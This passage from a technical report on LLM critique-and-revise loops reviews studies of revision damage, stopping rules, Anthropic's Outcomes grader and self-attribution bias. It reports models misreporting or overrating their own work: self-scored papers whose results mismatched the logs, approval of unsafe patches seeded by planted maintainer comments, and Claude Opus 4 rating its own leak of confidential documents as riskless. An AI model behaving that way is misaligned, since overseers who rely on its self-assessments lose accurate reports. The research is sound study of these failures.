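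For open-ended work, the closest test is *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays and humanities questions, and scored each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Scores barely changed when models revised without guidance for up to five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1, which checks its own reasoning as it works, lost 0.1 points. When told which checklist items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

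So these models could make corrections that they couldn't identify on their own. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the feedback repeated the scoring criteria, which a real critic wouldn't have. The models are also about a year old. Even so, the results give little reason to use a critic that knows nothing the creator didn't, unless the work is much easier to check than to write.

### What revision does to papers, reports and programs

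A reviser that fixes one part of a deliverable can damage other parts that nobody asked it to change. This problem doesn't arise with a test question, which has a single answer that a revision either changes or leaves alone.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three programming agents write 117 computer science papers. The agents were Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). After choosing an idea, running the experiments and writing the paper, each agent scored its own work and revised it if the score was too low, for up to three rounds. The table shows the share of revision rounds that raised, lowered or did not change the score.

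| Agent | Idea | Experiments | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100 / 0 / 0% | 88 / 8 / 4% | 43 / 34 / 23% |
| Codex | 35 / 51 / 15% | 78 / 20 / 2% | 64 / 29 / 7% |
| Kimi Code | 100 / 0 / 0% | 91 / 9 / 0% | 61 / 34 / 5% |

When Claude Code revised the written paper, the mean change in score was zero, and nearly a quarter of the rounds lowered the score. The researchers conclude that, in general, revising a paper tends to leave its score unchanged or lower it, but their figures don't support this for the other two agents, whose scores rose in most rounds, by 1.5 and 1.6 points on average.

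The agent that revised the drafts also gave all of these scores, so a higher score may mean only that the draft now suits its critic better. Kimi Code reported the largest improvements in its ideas and papers, but when the researchers compared its finished papers with the code and logs, 77% had results or settings that didn't match.

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a separate judge and directly measured the damage caused by revision. They tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each question came with an expert's list of points that a good report should cover. A model acting as the user picked a point that the first report had missed and asked for it in ordinary language. The researchers then checked whether the revised report covered that point and counted how many previously covered points now scored lower.

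The agents added what the user asked for more than 90% of the time, but they damaged an average of 31% of the points they had already covered. So when a user asked for one missing point, the revised report usually covered less overall. Even when asked to change only the formatting, such as by adding bullet points or a summary, the agents damaged 21% of the points, and coverage fell for every agent on every set of questions. They damaged fewer points, about 13%, when the user just asked them to reflect and revise, perhaps because specific requests lead to more aggressive editing.

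When asked to reflect, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research also returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. Over several turns, the agents undid their own corrections. Sonar's first revision included 90% of the requested points, but the fourth version of its report included only 66% of all the points requested by then, even though the earlier requests were still in its context.

In the model above, these agents had a very high *f* for the one point in the request but a very damaging *b* for everything else. The results call for some caution because a model judged whether each point was absent, partly covered or covered, and an inconsistent judge would record some damage even if a report hadn't changed. The agents also ran on fairly small models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Neither problem easily explains the reports that lost all their citations.

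Damage from revision can be harder to see in programs. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed code through ten rounds of revision and found that security faults accumulated faster in later rounds than in early ones, which is further evidence against a constant *b*. When asked explicitly for better security, the model often fixed obvious weaknesses and introduced subtler ones. The code generally looked more sophisticated after each round, so a developer who judged it by appearance would have trusted it more despite the added faults.

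*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar result from 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o, by now an old model. Security still degraded at a rate of 28.6% when the prompt told the model to strengthen it. The paper attributes this to "specification drift". Each round has to balance function, speed, ease of maintenance and security, and a security requirement that exists only as a line in the prompt gradually gets less weight. For example, a model revising a function to make it shorter or faster may delete the code that rejects invalid input as clutter, since the function still works for every normal user without it.

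### Protecting what was already right

A critic that checks only whether the reviser dealt with its findings will approve a draft that got worse elsewhere. The program that runs the loop can guard against this in four steps:

1. Save every version, along with a list of the checks it passed.
2. Compare the new version with the old one and flag any change that no finding asked for.
3. Repeat all the checks that the old version passed, including those for faults fixed in earlier rounds.
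4. If one of them now fails, restore the old passage and keep the other corrections. If the changes are too entangled to separate, go back to the old version.

Programmers call the third step regression testing. It can raise the break-even point substantially. Suppose the checks catch 80% of the damage and the program restores those passages. With *f* = 0.30, the effective *b* falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the break-even point rises from 86% to 97%. The draft that was 90% right would then improve to 92.1% instead of falling to 88.5%.

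Faults introduced by a revision can be hard to detect. A program can repeat a calculation or software test exactly, but a model that checks the revision against the brief may miss new faults just as it missed old ones. Code also needs separate security tests, because if a revision deletes an input check, nothing fails until someone enters invalid input.

It also helps to revise in a way that does less damage. Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on two of their agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step edit plan before the agent saw it. In the other, a separate, fairly small model, chosen because it follows instructions well, revised the report using web search. The last two columns give the change from the first report, in percentage points.

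| Agent and method | Earlier points damaged | Coverage | Citations that support their claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Deep Research alone | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| with an edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| with a separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu alone | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| with an edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| with a separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both remedies cut the damage by roughly half or more, and coverage rose instead of falling for OpenAI's agent. But the separate reviser made the citations worse in both cases. Rechecking only coverage would have made this look like a clear success, so the sources have to be checked too. Chen and colleagues also found that agents did less damage when a request named several missing points at once, which is a reason to send the reviser all the findings together.

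Another option is to decide beforehand which drafts to revise. Zhang trained a small program, called a gate, to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time, and 86.0% with the gate. On causal inference, revision every time would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether the test data stayed separate from the data used to tune the gates.

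All of these figures count one broken item as exactly as bad as one unfixed item, which is often wrong. Zhang's formula for the value of a revision includes a weight, *λ*, for the harm of a broken item relative to the benefit of a fix. Adding it to the model changes the limit to

*f* / (*f* + *λb*)

If a new security hole is five times as harmful as an old fault left in place, the limit drops from 86% to 55% for the same *f* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05.

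## When to stop, and what another round costs

A developer who allows too few rounds delivers work with faults that the critic would have caught. Too many rounds waste money and time, and they can make a good draft worse if the revisions introduce more faults than they fix. Most loops therefore combine a quality test with a cap on the number of rounds.

### How each stopping rule fails

The most obvious rule is to stop when the critic approves the draft, but some critics never do. Anthropic's sample evaluator, for example, withheld a pass from correct code because it could still suggest type hints. Other critics approve too readily. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested Reflexion, a method in which a model checks its own answer and retries only if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged itself correct on all 300 maths questions and never retried,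 although about a quarter of its school-level answers and over half of its competition-level answers were wrong. Nothing in the output showed that the loop had stopped working, so it's worth logging how often a critic asks for changes.

Stopping at a score threshold, such as 8 out of 10, prevents endless revision over minor complaints, but a high average can hide a serious fault. A well-written market brief might score 8 even if a total is wrong by a factor of ten. Setting a threshold for each criterion avoids this. Repeated grading also gives a bad draft several chances to pass. If the critic wrongly passes a particular faulty draft 20% of the time, and the creator keeps resubmitting it without fixing the fault, the draft has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five independent gradings.

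Stopping when no serious finding remains avoids extra rounds over trivial complaints. But this rule relies on the critic's severity ratings, and Rajasekaran's early critic found real faults and then dismissed them as minor. Defining severity in the rubric helps, for example by counting every wrong figure as serious.

Another option is to stop when the draft is no longer improving. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a system that reviews and revises applications for telescope time. It stops after three rounds, or earlier if two successive drafts have a cosine similarity (a numerical measure of how alike two texts are) above 0.90 and the score has changed by less than one point. It requires both conditions because random variation in either measure could end the loop early. However, a stuck loop can look much like a finished one. AstroReview's creator sometimes made only superficial edits, and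 its reviewer sometimes repeated the same comments. An important correction can also barely change the text, as when €12 million becomes €120 million in the market brief.

A fixed number of rounds guarantees that the loop ends and makes its cost predictable, but ignores whether the draft needs more work. The right number also varies by model. In *From Implicit Exploration to Structured Reasoning* (2025), the stronger of two models did best after one refinement and the smaller after two, and further rounds introduced noise. The loop still needs a cap in case nothing else stops it, and the program should report a draft stopped by the cap as unfinished, not passed.

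Where possible, a program should measure the stopping condition. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends conditions such as the number of tests passed. In its example, work on a web page stops when the page's score on an automated quality test reaches 90, or after five tries. This avoids both leniency and nitpicking, but only for what the test measures.

### The best version need not be the last

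Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compared several stopping rules on the same drafts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote six successive answers to each of 60 questions, with criticism after each draft. Shrivastava then worked out which draft each rule would have returned. The sixth drafts averaged 0.670 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Draft returned, on average | Tokens compared with six drafts | Change in quality |
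|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Return the third draft | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Combine several signals, scoring every draft | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-scoring draft with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The critic never approved a draft before the cap, though the program only recognized approval in comments beginning with "APPROVED". The combined rule stopped early but cost more than twice as much as running all six rounds, because a model had to score every draft. Only the choice made with hindsight clearly improved on the sixth draft, and the first draft's small lead could be due to chance.

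Shrivastava concludes that deciding when to stop is easy and that identifying the best draft is the open problem. The gain of 0.115 probably overstates the benefit of picking the best draft. The scores were noisy, so the highest of six would usually beat the average even if all six drafts were equally good. But the questions had short answers, which leave less room for improvement than a report does.

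Other evidence also suggests that a loop shouldn't automatically return its last draft. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model repeatedly refined its answers without a judge, and its ninth answer beat its sixth only 40% of the time. When a judge compared each new answer with the previous one and kept the better one, the fourth answer beat the original in every comparison. Rajasekaran also often preferred a middle version of a web page to the last one. A loop should therefore replace its current best version only when a new one beats it.

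### Whether the next round is worth its cost

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat stopping as a decision about expected gain and cost. Let *x* be the score of the best version so far, *β* the value of a perfect score, and *c* the cost of another round. With *x*′ for the best score after that round, the value of being at stage *k* is

*V*ₖ(*x*) = max{ *βx*, −*c* + E[*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*′)] }

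The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the expected value of paying for another round and then deciding again. The program keeps the best version, so *x* never falls. If the expected improvement also shrinks as *x* rises, a round that isn't worth its cost now won't become worthwhile later. The decision then reduces to a simple comparison: continue only while

*β* × E[*x*′ − *x*] > *c*

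Hammar and colleagues ran three small commercial models for ten rounds on 50 programming tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew roughly linearly. A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If a perfect score were worth $1, another round would be worthwhile only when the developer expected it to raise the score by more than 0.01.

The score in this experiment came from running the code and measuring its speed and memory use. A market brief has no such score, and a critic's rating is a poor substitute if the critic is lenient. The cost of a round includes the creator's tokens as well as the critic's. In Anthropic's music-program experiment, making the changes cost about four times as much as the reviews. If the creator rereads every earlier draft and comment, each round costs more than the one before.

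### Anthropic's Outcomes

Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure, includes a ready-made version of the loop called Outcomes. A developer supplies a description of the deliverable and a rubric. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the service then sets up a critic, called the grader, in a separate context window so that the creator's choices don't influence it. The grader judges each criterion separately and sends its explanation back to the creator. The loop allows three iterations by default, and a developer can raise the limit to 20.

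Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The session becomes idle. |
| `needs_revision` | The creator starts another iteration. |
| `max_iterations_reached` | The creator gets one closing turn, with no further grading. |
| `failed` | The session becomes idle because the rubric doesn't fit the deliverable, for example if it contradicts the description. |
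| `interrupted` | Work on the outcome stops, and the developer can start a new one. |

The documentation doesn't identify the grader's model, but Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain in *Outcomes*, part of Anthropic's cookbook of worked examples for developers, that every grading uses a fresh grader with the same model and tools as the writer. Outcomes therefore provides fresh-context review but not cross-model review.

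Their example is a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The task listed seven topics, and the writer could cite at most six sources, each with a word-for-word quotation. The rubric required more than the task did. For example, it required electricity demand charges to be given as a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. It also required a named charging company's profit or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report, cited to the filing on the US securities regulator's website. The grader had to open every source, find the quotation, and check that it supported the claim.

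The first draft covered five of the seven topics adequately. It described demand charges without giving a figure, and it cited a news site for the charging company EVgo's financial loss. The writer added a charge of $20 per kilowatt and cited a document on the regulator's site for the loss. The second grader passed six topics but rejected the new source, a press release EVgo had filed with the regulator. The writer replaced it with a page from EVgo's annual report, and the third grader passed all seven topics and all six citations. The run took 12 minutes and 56 seconds.

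Nowicki and Bhat credit the rubric for both rejections. They warn that unless the rubric requires graders to produce evidence, they tend to approve everything and most first drafts pass. But the writer received only the description, so the grader rejected its drafts for missing requirements it had never been given. Including those requirements in the original request might have made one or both revisions unnecessary, as clearer prompts did in earlier experiments.

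The approved brief still appears to fall short of the rubric in two places. The quotation for EVgo's loss is a financial table's heading with no loss figure, so it doesn't support the claim. The rubric also asked for the most recent filing, but the run took place in May 2026 and the brief used the annual report for 2024. Listed American companies report every quarter, so a newer filing almost certainly existed. The grader missed both problems even though it had opened the source and confirmed the quotation.

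Nowicki and Bhat say that if every run reaches the limit with the same kind of complaint, the writer can't act on the feedback and more iterations won't help. Each iteration also repeats work, since a fresh grader has to open all the sources again. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* lists the price as the usual token rates plus $0.08 per hour of active running time. The time charge for this brief would be less than two cents, so tokens almost certainly made up most of the cost.

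Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using Outcomes had a success rate up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It also reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These figures come from Anthropic's internal tests, and the company did not publish the number of tasks or how many tokens each method used, so some of the gain may come from using more tokens.

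### Other ways to spend the same budget

A revision loop may beat a single draft only because it uses more computing. A fairer comparison uses the same amount of computing for independent attempts and takes their most common answer. Huang and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 for debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating each school maths question gave nine responses in total and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

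Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested a critic that scores finished solutions so that a program can choose the best. If the model writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, the cost, measured in solutions, is

*S*(1 + *λV*)

where *λ* is the length of a check relative to a solution. With *λ* = 2 and 32 checks, each solution costs 65 times as much as an unchecked one, so four checked solutions cost as much as 260 unchecked ones. On competition maths, Llama-3.1-8B needed eight times as much computing to match a vote this way, and 128 times as much to beat the best vote by 3.8%. The critic was more useful on hard problems and at large budgets, where extra votes had stopped helping. This was a test of selection, however, and the critic never sent a solution back for revision.

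Mirzaei tested revision with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, comparing up to seven methods with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens. The vote was significantly better in ten of the 36 comparisons and significantly worse in none. With the largest model, three rounds of Self-Refine scored 88.7% on school maths and 66.7% on competition maths, the same as a single answer, but used almost five times as many tokens. Votes that used as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 92.3% and 73.0%.

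He also gave the model eight of its own answers and asked it to choose the best. On competition maths, the 3-billion-parameter model chose a right answer 52.0% of the time, while the most common of the eight answers was right 69.3% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the gap shrank to two points or less and was no longer significant. These are small, older models, so the results don't show whether a current frontier model would do better with a revision loop or a vote.

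Revision loops have beaten independent attempts in some comparisons at similar budgets. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a model wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a learning agent's behaviour during training. Iterative refinement beat the best of three independent attempts by 97.6% to 92.3% on one task and 86.7% to 60.1% on another, and tied on a third. In *SimAuthor* (2026), where a model wrote scientific simulators, 100 iterative attempts beat the best of about 380 independent ones on all six tasks. A developer can run a reward function or a simulator to see how well it works, so each revision can draw on new information, whereas the maths loops had only the model's opinion of its own answer.

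*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation less well, because the feedback came from a supervising model. The loop beat a vote among five answers by 94.9% to 89.9% on graduate-level science questions and by 50.0% to 41.7% on programming. But the comparison used the number of rounds that worked best on each benchmark, which somewhat favours the loop.

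There is little direct evidence for reports and other long deliverables. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving the quality of AI-written code, found no study aimed at quality that gave the methods it compared equal budgets. Voting is also hard to apply to a whole market brief because no two drafts will be the same. A vote across several drafts could pick a figure for the market's size, but someone or something would still have to choose between the briefs or combine them.

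### Reviewing the same draft again

Extra money can also pay for more reviews of a single draft. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Song (2026) reused the 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors from his earlier experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece in a fresh session and wrote questions about it. Another session answered as the author, and a new reviewer then looked for further errors with those questions and answers in its context.

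| | One review | Two reviews with questions and answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted errors found per piece | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| False findings per piece | 5.23 | 8.47 |
| Precision | 29.7% | 20.4% |
| Recall | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| F1 | 37.6% | 30.3% |

The second review found more errors, but false findings rose by 62%. It added about nine false findings for each new real one, and on half of the pieces it found nothing new. Song attributes the extra false findings to pressure on the reviewer to report something after it has found the easier errors. Some reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the work, and instructions to avoid this helped only partly.

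Song's conclusion that one round of review works best is too strong for a revision loop, because nobody in the experiment revised the work between reviews. In a loop, the second critic sees a changed draft that may contain new faults, and someone has to check those changes. The experiment is better evidence against asking for "new errors" in a draft that hasn't changed. The right number of rounds also depends on the deliverable. An extra 8 points of recall could justify many false findings if a missed fault would be dangerous and the creator can reject bad findings.

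The measurements need some caution too. Song counts repeated reports of the same error against precision, though precision still falls from about 34% to 26% without them. A single review scored a higher F1 than in his earlier experiment, which he attributes to a better program for matching findings to planted errors. But the number of findings per piece also rose from 4.5 to 9.3, which a change in matching can't explain.

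Song's alternative is to run three independent reviews in parallel and keep only the findings that appear in at least two. This raised F1 from 37.6% for one review to 39.3%, at three times the cost.

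## Why a critic in the same conversation is lenient

Every review in Song's experiment ran in a new session, which had to read the piece from the start. Khullar and colleagues find that a model judges its own work less accurately in the session that wrote it. They acknowledge that checking the draft in the same session is simpler and also cheaper, because the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation.

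### What the producing conversation adds

A critic in a fresh context may have only the request and the draft. A critic in the producing conversation also has:

- the user's other instructions and comments, including any hint of what the user hopes to hear;
- the creator's earlier reasoning, with its searches, calculations and rejected alternatives;
- the draft as one of the model's own turns, because the chat format labels each message as the user's or the model's.

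Some of the earlier conversation helps the critic. The creator of the market brief may have noted which exchange rate it used, which would keep the critic from wrongly flagging the currency conversion. But a mistake such as the €12 million total may also be in the creator's notes and outline, so the critic sees three matching figures that all come from the same error.

### Holding on to an earlier answer

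Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much a visible earlier answer influences a model. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then let it answer again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. (The researchers invented this adviser so that they could control what it recommended.)

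Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one, and 13.1% of the time when it could. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, which is the closest case to asking a creator to review its draft without new information, Gemma never changed it. Seeing the answer again also made Gemma overconfident in it by 21 percentage points on average.

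Further experiments tested three possible explanations:

- **Copying.** Gemma might have repeated its answer without rereading the question. The researchers gave it a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair, and swapped its right answer for the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for right answers, so it wasn't just copying. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task chosen because the model could do it perfectly.
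- **A preference for text over memory.** A written answer might outweigh knowledge stored in the weights. But the effect persisted with fictional cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.
- **Ownership.** When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

The last result suggests the model favors answers it takes to be its own, rather than any answer it sees. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. These were multiple-choice questions, however, and a report gives a critic many more ways to be partly right.

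### Agreeing with the user

The same models can also give in too easily. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

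so it should keep the answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it only 37% sure, and it would switch.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found a similar weakness when the objection came from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected counterarguments from other models that had answered differently. Each model then received a counterargument either as the user's next message or side by side with its original answer and a request to choose the better one. GPT-4.1 accepted the counterargument 36.2% of the time when it came from a user and 26.5% in the side-by-side comparison. When its original answer had been right, the rates were 23.5% and 13.4%. Every model except GPT-4o mini was more easily persuaded by a user.

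Models accepted a user's bare assertion, such as "The answer should be C", 84.5% of the time on average, and 75.7% of the time when their original answer was right. Kim and Khashabi recommend asking for an evaluation in a new session.

Agreeing with the user makes a critic lenient only if the user seems satisfied. "This looks great, just give it a quick check" encourages the critic to approve the draft, whereas "Are you sure about the growth rate?" may lead it to replace a correct figure. In an automatic loop, the user doesn't comment between the draft and the review, but the conversation may already show that the company is eager to expand. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive agreeableness from perspective sycophancy, in which a model mirrors the user's point of view. Perspective sycophancy could lead a critic to approve an optimistic sales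 forecast without anyone asking it to.

### Losing track of a long conversation

Accuracy declines as the context fills, so a critic may overlook part of the original task, such as a request for competitors' prices, when it is far back in the conversation behind search results and abandoned outlines. Chen and colleagues' research agents also dropped points that users had requested earlier.

It isn't clear how much a poor memory for the request contributes to leniency. Khullar and colleagues didn't test conversations with many turns, or long ones in which software had replaced earlier parts with a summary. Unlike the other causes, which lead a critic to excuse the draft's faults, a poor memory would make it overlook the requirement itself.

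### The same work in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested the effect of presenting the draft as the model's own turn. They compared ratings of the same work in three formats:

- **Same turn:** the model writes the work and rates it in one reply.
- **Previous turn:** the work appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **New context:** the work appears in a user's message, with nothing to imply that the rater wrote it.

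The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven. In one test, a model wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely they were to be correct. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked.

AUROC summarises the ratings as the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

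| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---:|---:|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, so the bias was worst on the patches a critic is needed to catch. A score of 0.99 is high for a model that hasn't run the code, so the bad patches in this set were probably easy to recognise. The drop may be larger or smaller for subtler faults.

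In another test, the researchers added comments to a project's files that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged unsafe code, such as database commands that an attacker could alter. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice and asked it whether to approve them, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

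In a simulated office where an AI agent could forward confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Two obvious remedies did little. One was to change the stated author. When the patch was in a user's message, telling the model that it or another model had written the patch usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The conversation's structure mattered much more. This is consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' result, because they removed ownership from an answer that the model would otherwise have taken as its own, whereas Khullar and colleagues added a claim of ownership to text from a user.

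The other remedy, giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for hidden reasoning before it rated the code, produced no consistent improvement. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because a long stretch of new reasoning made the earlier work seem less like the model's own.

### Whether authorship or the judge makes the difference

The bias was usually strongest when the judge had actually written the work. A badly worded prompt that raises everyone's scores would not explain that difference.

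One piece of evidence for this claim compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's code. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it changes both the judge and the judge's relationship to the author. Sonnet's AUROC was 0.99 even when the code appeared in Sonnet's own turn, but Sonnet may just be better at judging these patches or less prone to the bias. The drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 avoids this problem if GPT-5 gave all of those ratings. The description of the chart indicates that it did, but another passage in the paper names Sonnet as the judge.

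Khullar and colleagues provide better evidence in grids that pair every judge with every author. Each cell shows how much a judge's average rating changes when the same patches appear in the judge's own turn instead of a new context. Ratings tend to rise most when the judge and the author are the same model. Self-preference, a model's preference for its own outputs, can't explain these increases because the patches in each comparison are identical.

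The bias varied by model and task, so a developer can't assume the same amount of leniency in every case. Seven of ten models became harsher on average when the conversation attributed to them an essay that none of the models had written. Gemma 3 27B became harsher by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74. In the computer-use tests, however, models underestimated the risk of actions that they hadn't chosen but that appeared as their own.

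### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also fail to correct its own error while it is still writing. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted identical errors into either the user's message or the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. For example, the error might be giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model pointed out that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped there without correcting it.

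Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, because its recovery rate falls by three quarters. The average blind spot for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. This figure is relative to the errors they could correct for a user, so it isn't the share of all errors they missed. The table shows how often they reached the right answer.

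| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In its reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistakes added to school maths solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| A language model's own mistakes in harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The gap shows that the models often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Among closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Tsui describes the effect as consistent across model families, but on the trivial questions Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-14B from only 0.4%.

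Tsui's explanation is that most training examples show a polished answer, and few show a mistake being corrected. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training datasets. The typical example in five ordinary datasets had none, while two datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 per example. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with more self-correction, and its accuracy on school maths problems after a mistake in its own solution rose from 2% to 36%.

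He also found evidence that the role label itself suppresses correction. He used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two conditions to shift how it processed an error in its own reply, so that the activity was closer to the pattern for a user's message. On the same maths problems, this raised the untrained Llama model's accuracy from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

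Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had a small or even negative blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6% of the school maths errors in its own reply and 88.9% of those in a user's message. This is compatible with the finding that more reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-attribution bias, because the tasks are different. Tsui measured whether a model recovers from errors while solving a problem, and Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates work it has already finished. A model could be good at the first and still too generous at the second.

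The same difference limits how far the 64.5% figure applies to critics. Tsui didn't ask the model to check the text in its own reply, whereas a critic is explicitly told to look for faults. If one word can remove most of the blind spot, such an instruction may remove much of it too. Khullar and colleagues' results are more relevant to review, because their models were lenient even when asked for a judgement.

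### How much leniency hides

Tests with inserted errors show that a blind spot exists, but they don't measure how many of a model's own errors go uncorrected because of it. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and failed to correct. When he presented these as a user's work, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of mistakes the models knew enough to correct. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, or they may have failed to use what they knew even in the new format.

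For these models, then, presenting the work as someone else's would have left at least 89% of their errors uncorrected. Stronger models may do much better, particularly with a rubric and tools. A critic can miss a fault because it is lenient or because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, and moving to a new conversation only helps with leniency. Song proposes fresh sessions partly to avoid the blind spot, although his first experiment didn't measure it directly.

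### Why a critic can look better in tests than in use

Developers often test critics on a fixed set of drafts with known faults, which is convenient because every critic gets the same material and people have to label it only once. But if other models or people wrote the drafts, the test may not trigger the bias that appears when a critic reviews its own work. Developers may see almost no leniency even if they put each of these drafts in the critic's own turn, as in real use.

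A modest bias can greatly increase how many faulty drafts a critic approves. Suppose a critic's ratings of other authors' faulty drafts are normally distributed, with an average of 4 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The developer sets the pass mark at 7, two standard deviations above the average, so about 2% of these drafts pass. If the critic rates its own faulty drafts 1.5 points higher, the pass mark is only one standard deviation above their average, and about 16% pass.

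Planted errors can cause a similar problem, since the critic's model didn't make the mistake or produce the reasoning that led to it. In a more realistic test, the creator writes the drafts and the critic reviews them in exactly the format that the finished product will use. For programs, the developer can compare the ratings with test results, as Khullar and colleagues did. For reports, people have to check at least a sample. Having the critic rate the same drafts again in a new context is an easy additional test. If the scores fall, mostly on the drafts that people found faulty, the original conversation was making the critic lenient.

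## Review in a fresh context

If the conversation that produced a draft makes its critic lenient, the obvious remedy is to hold the review somewhere else. Fresh-context review takes four steps:

1. Export the draft as the file the client would receive, without the creator's notes.
2. Open a new session, and switch off any feature that carries over notes from earlier conversations.
3. Supply the draft and a review prompt.
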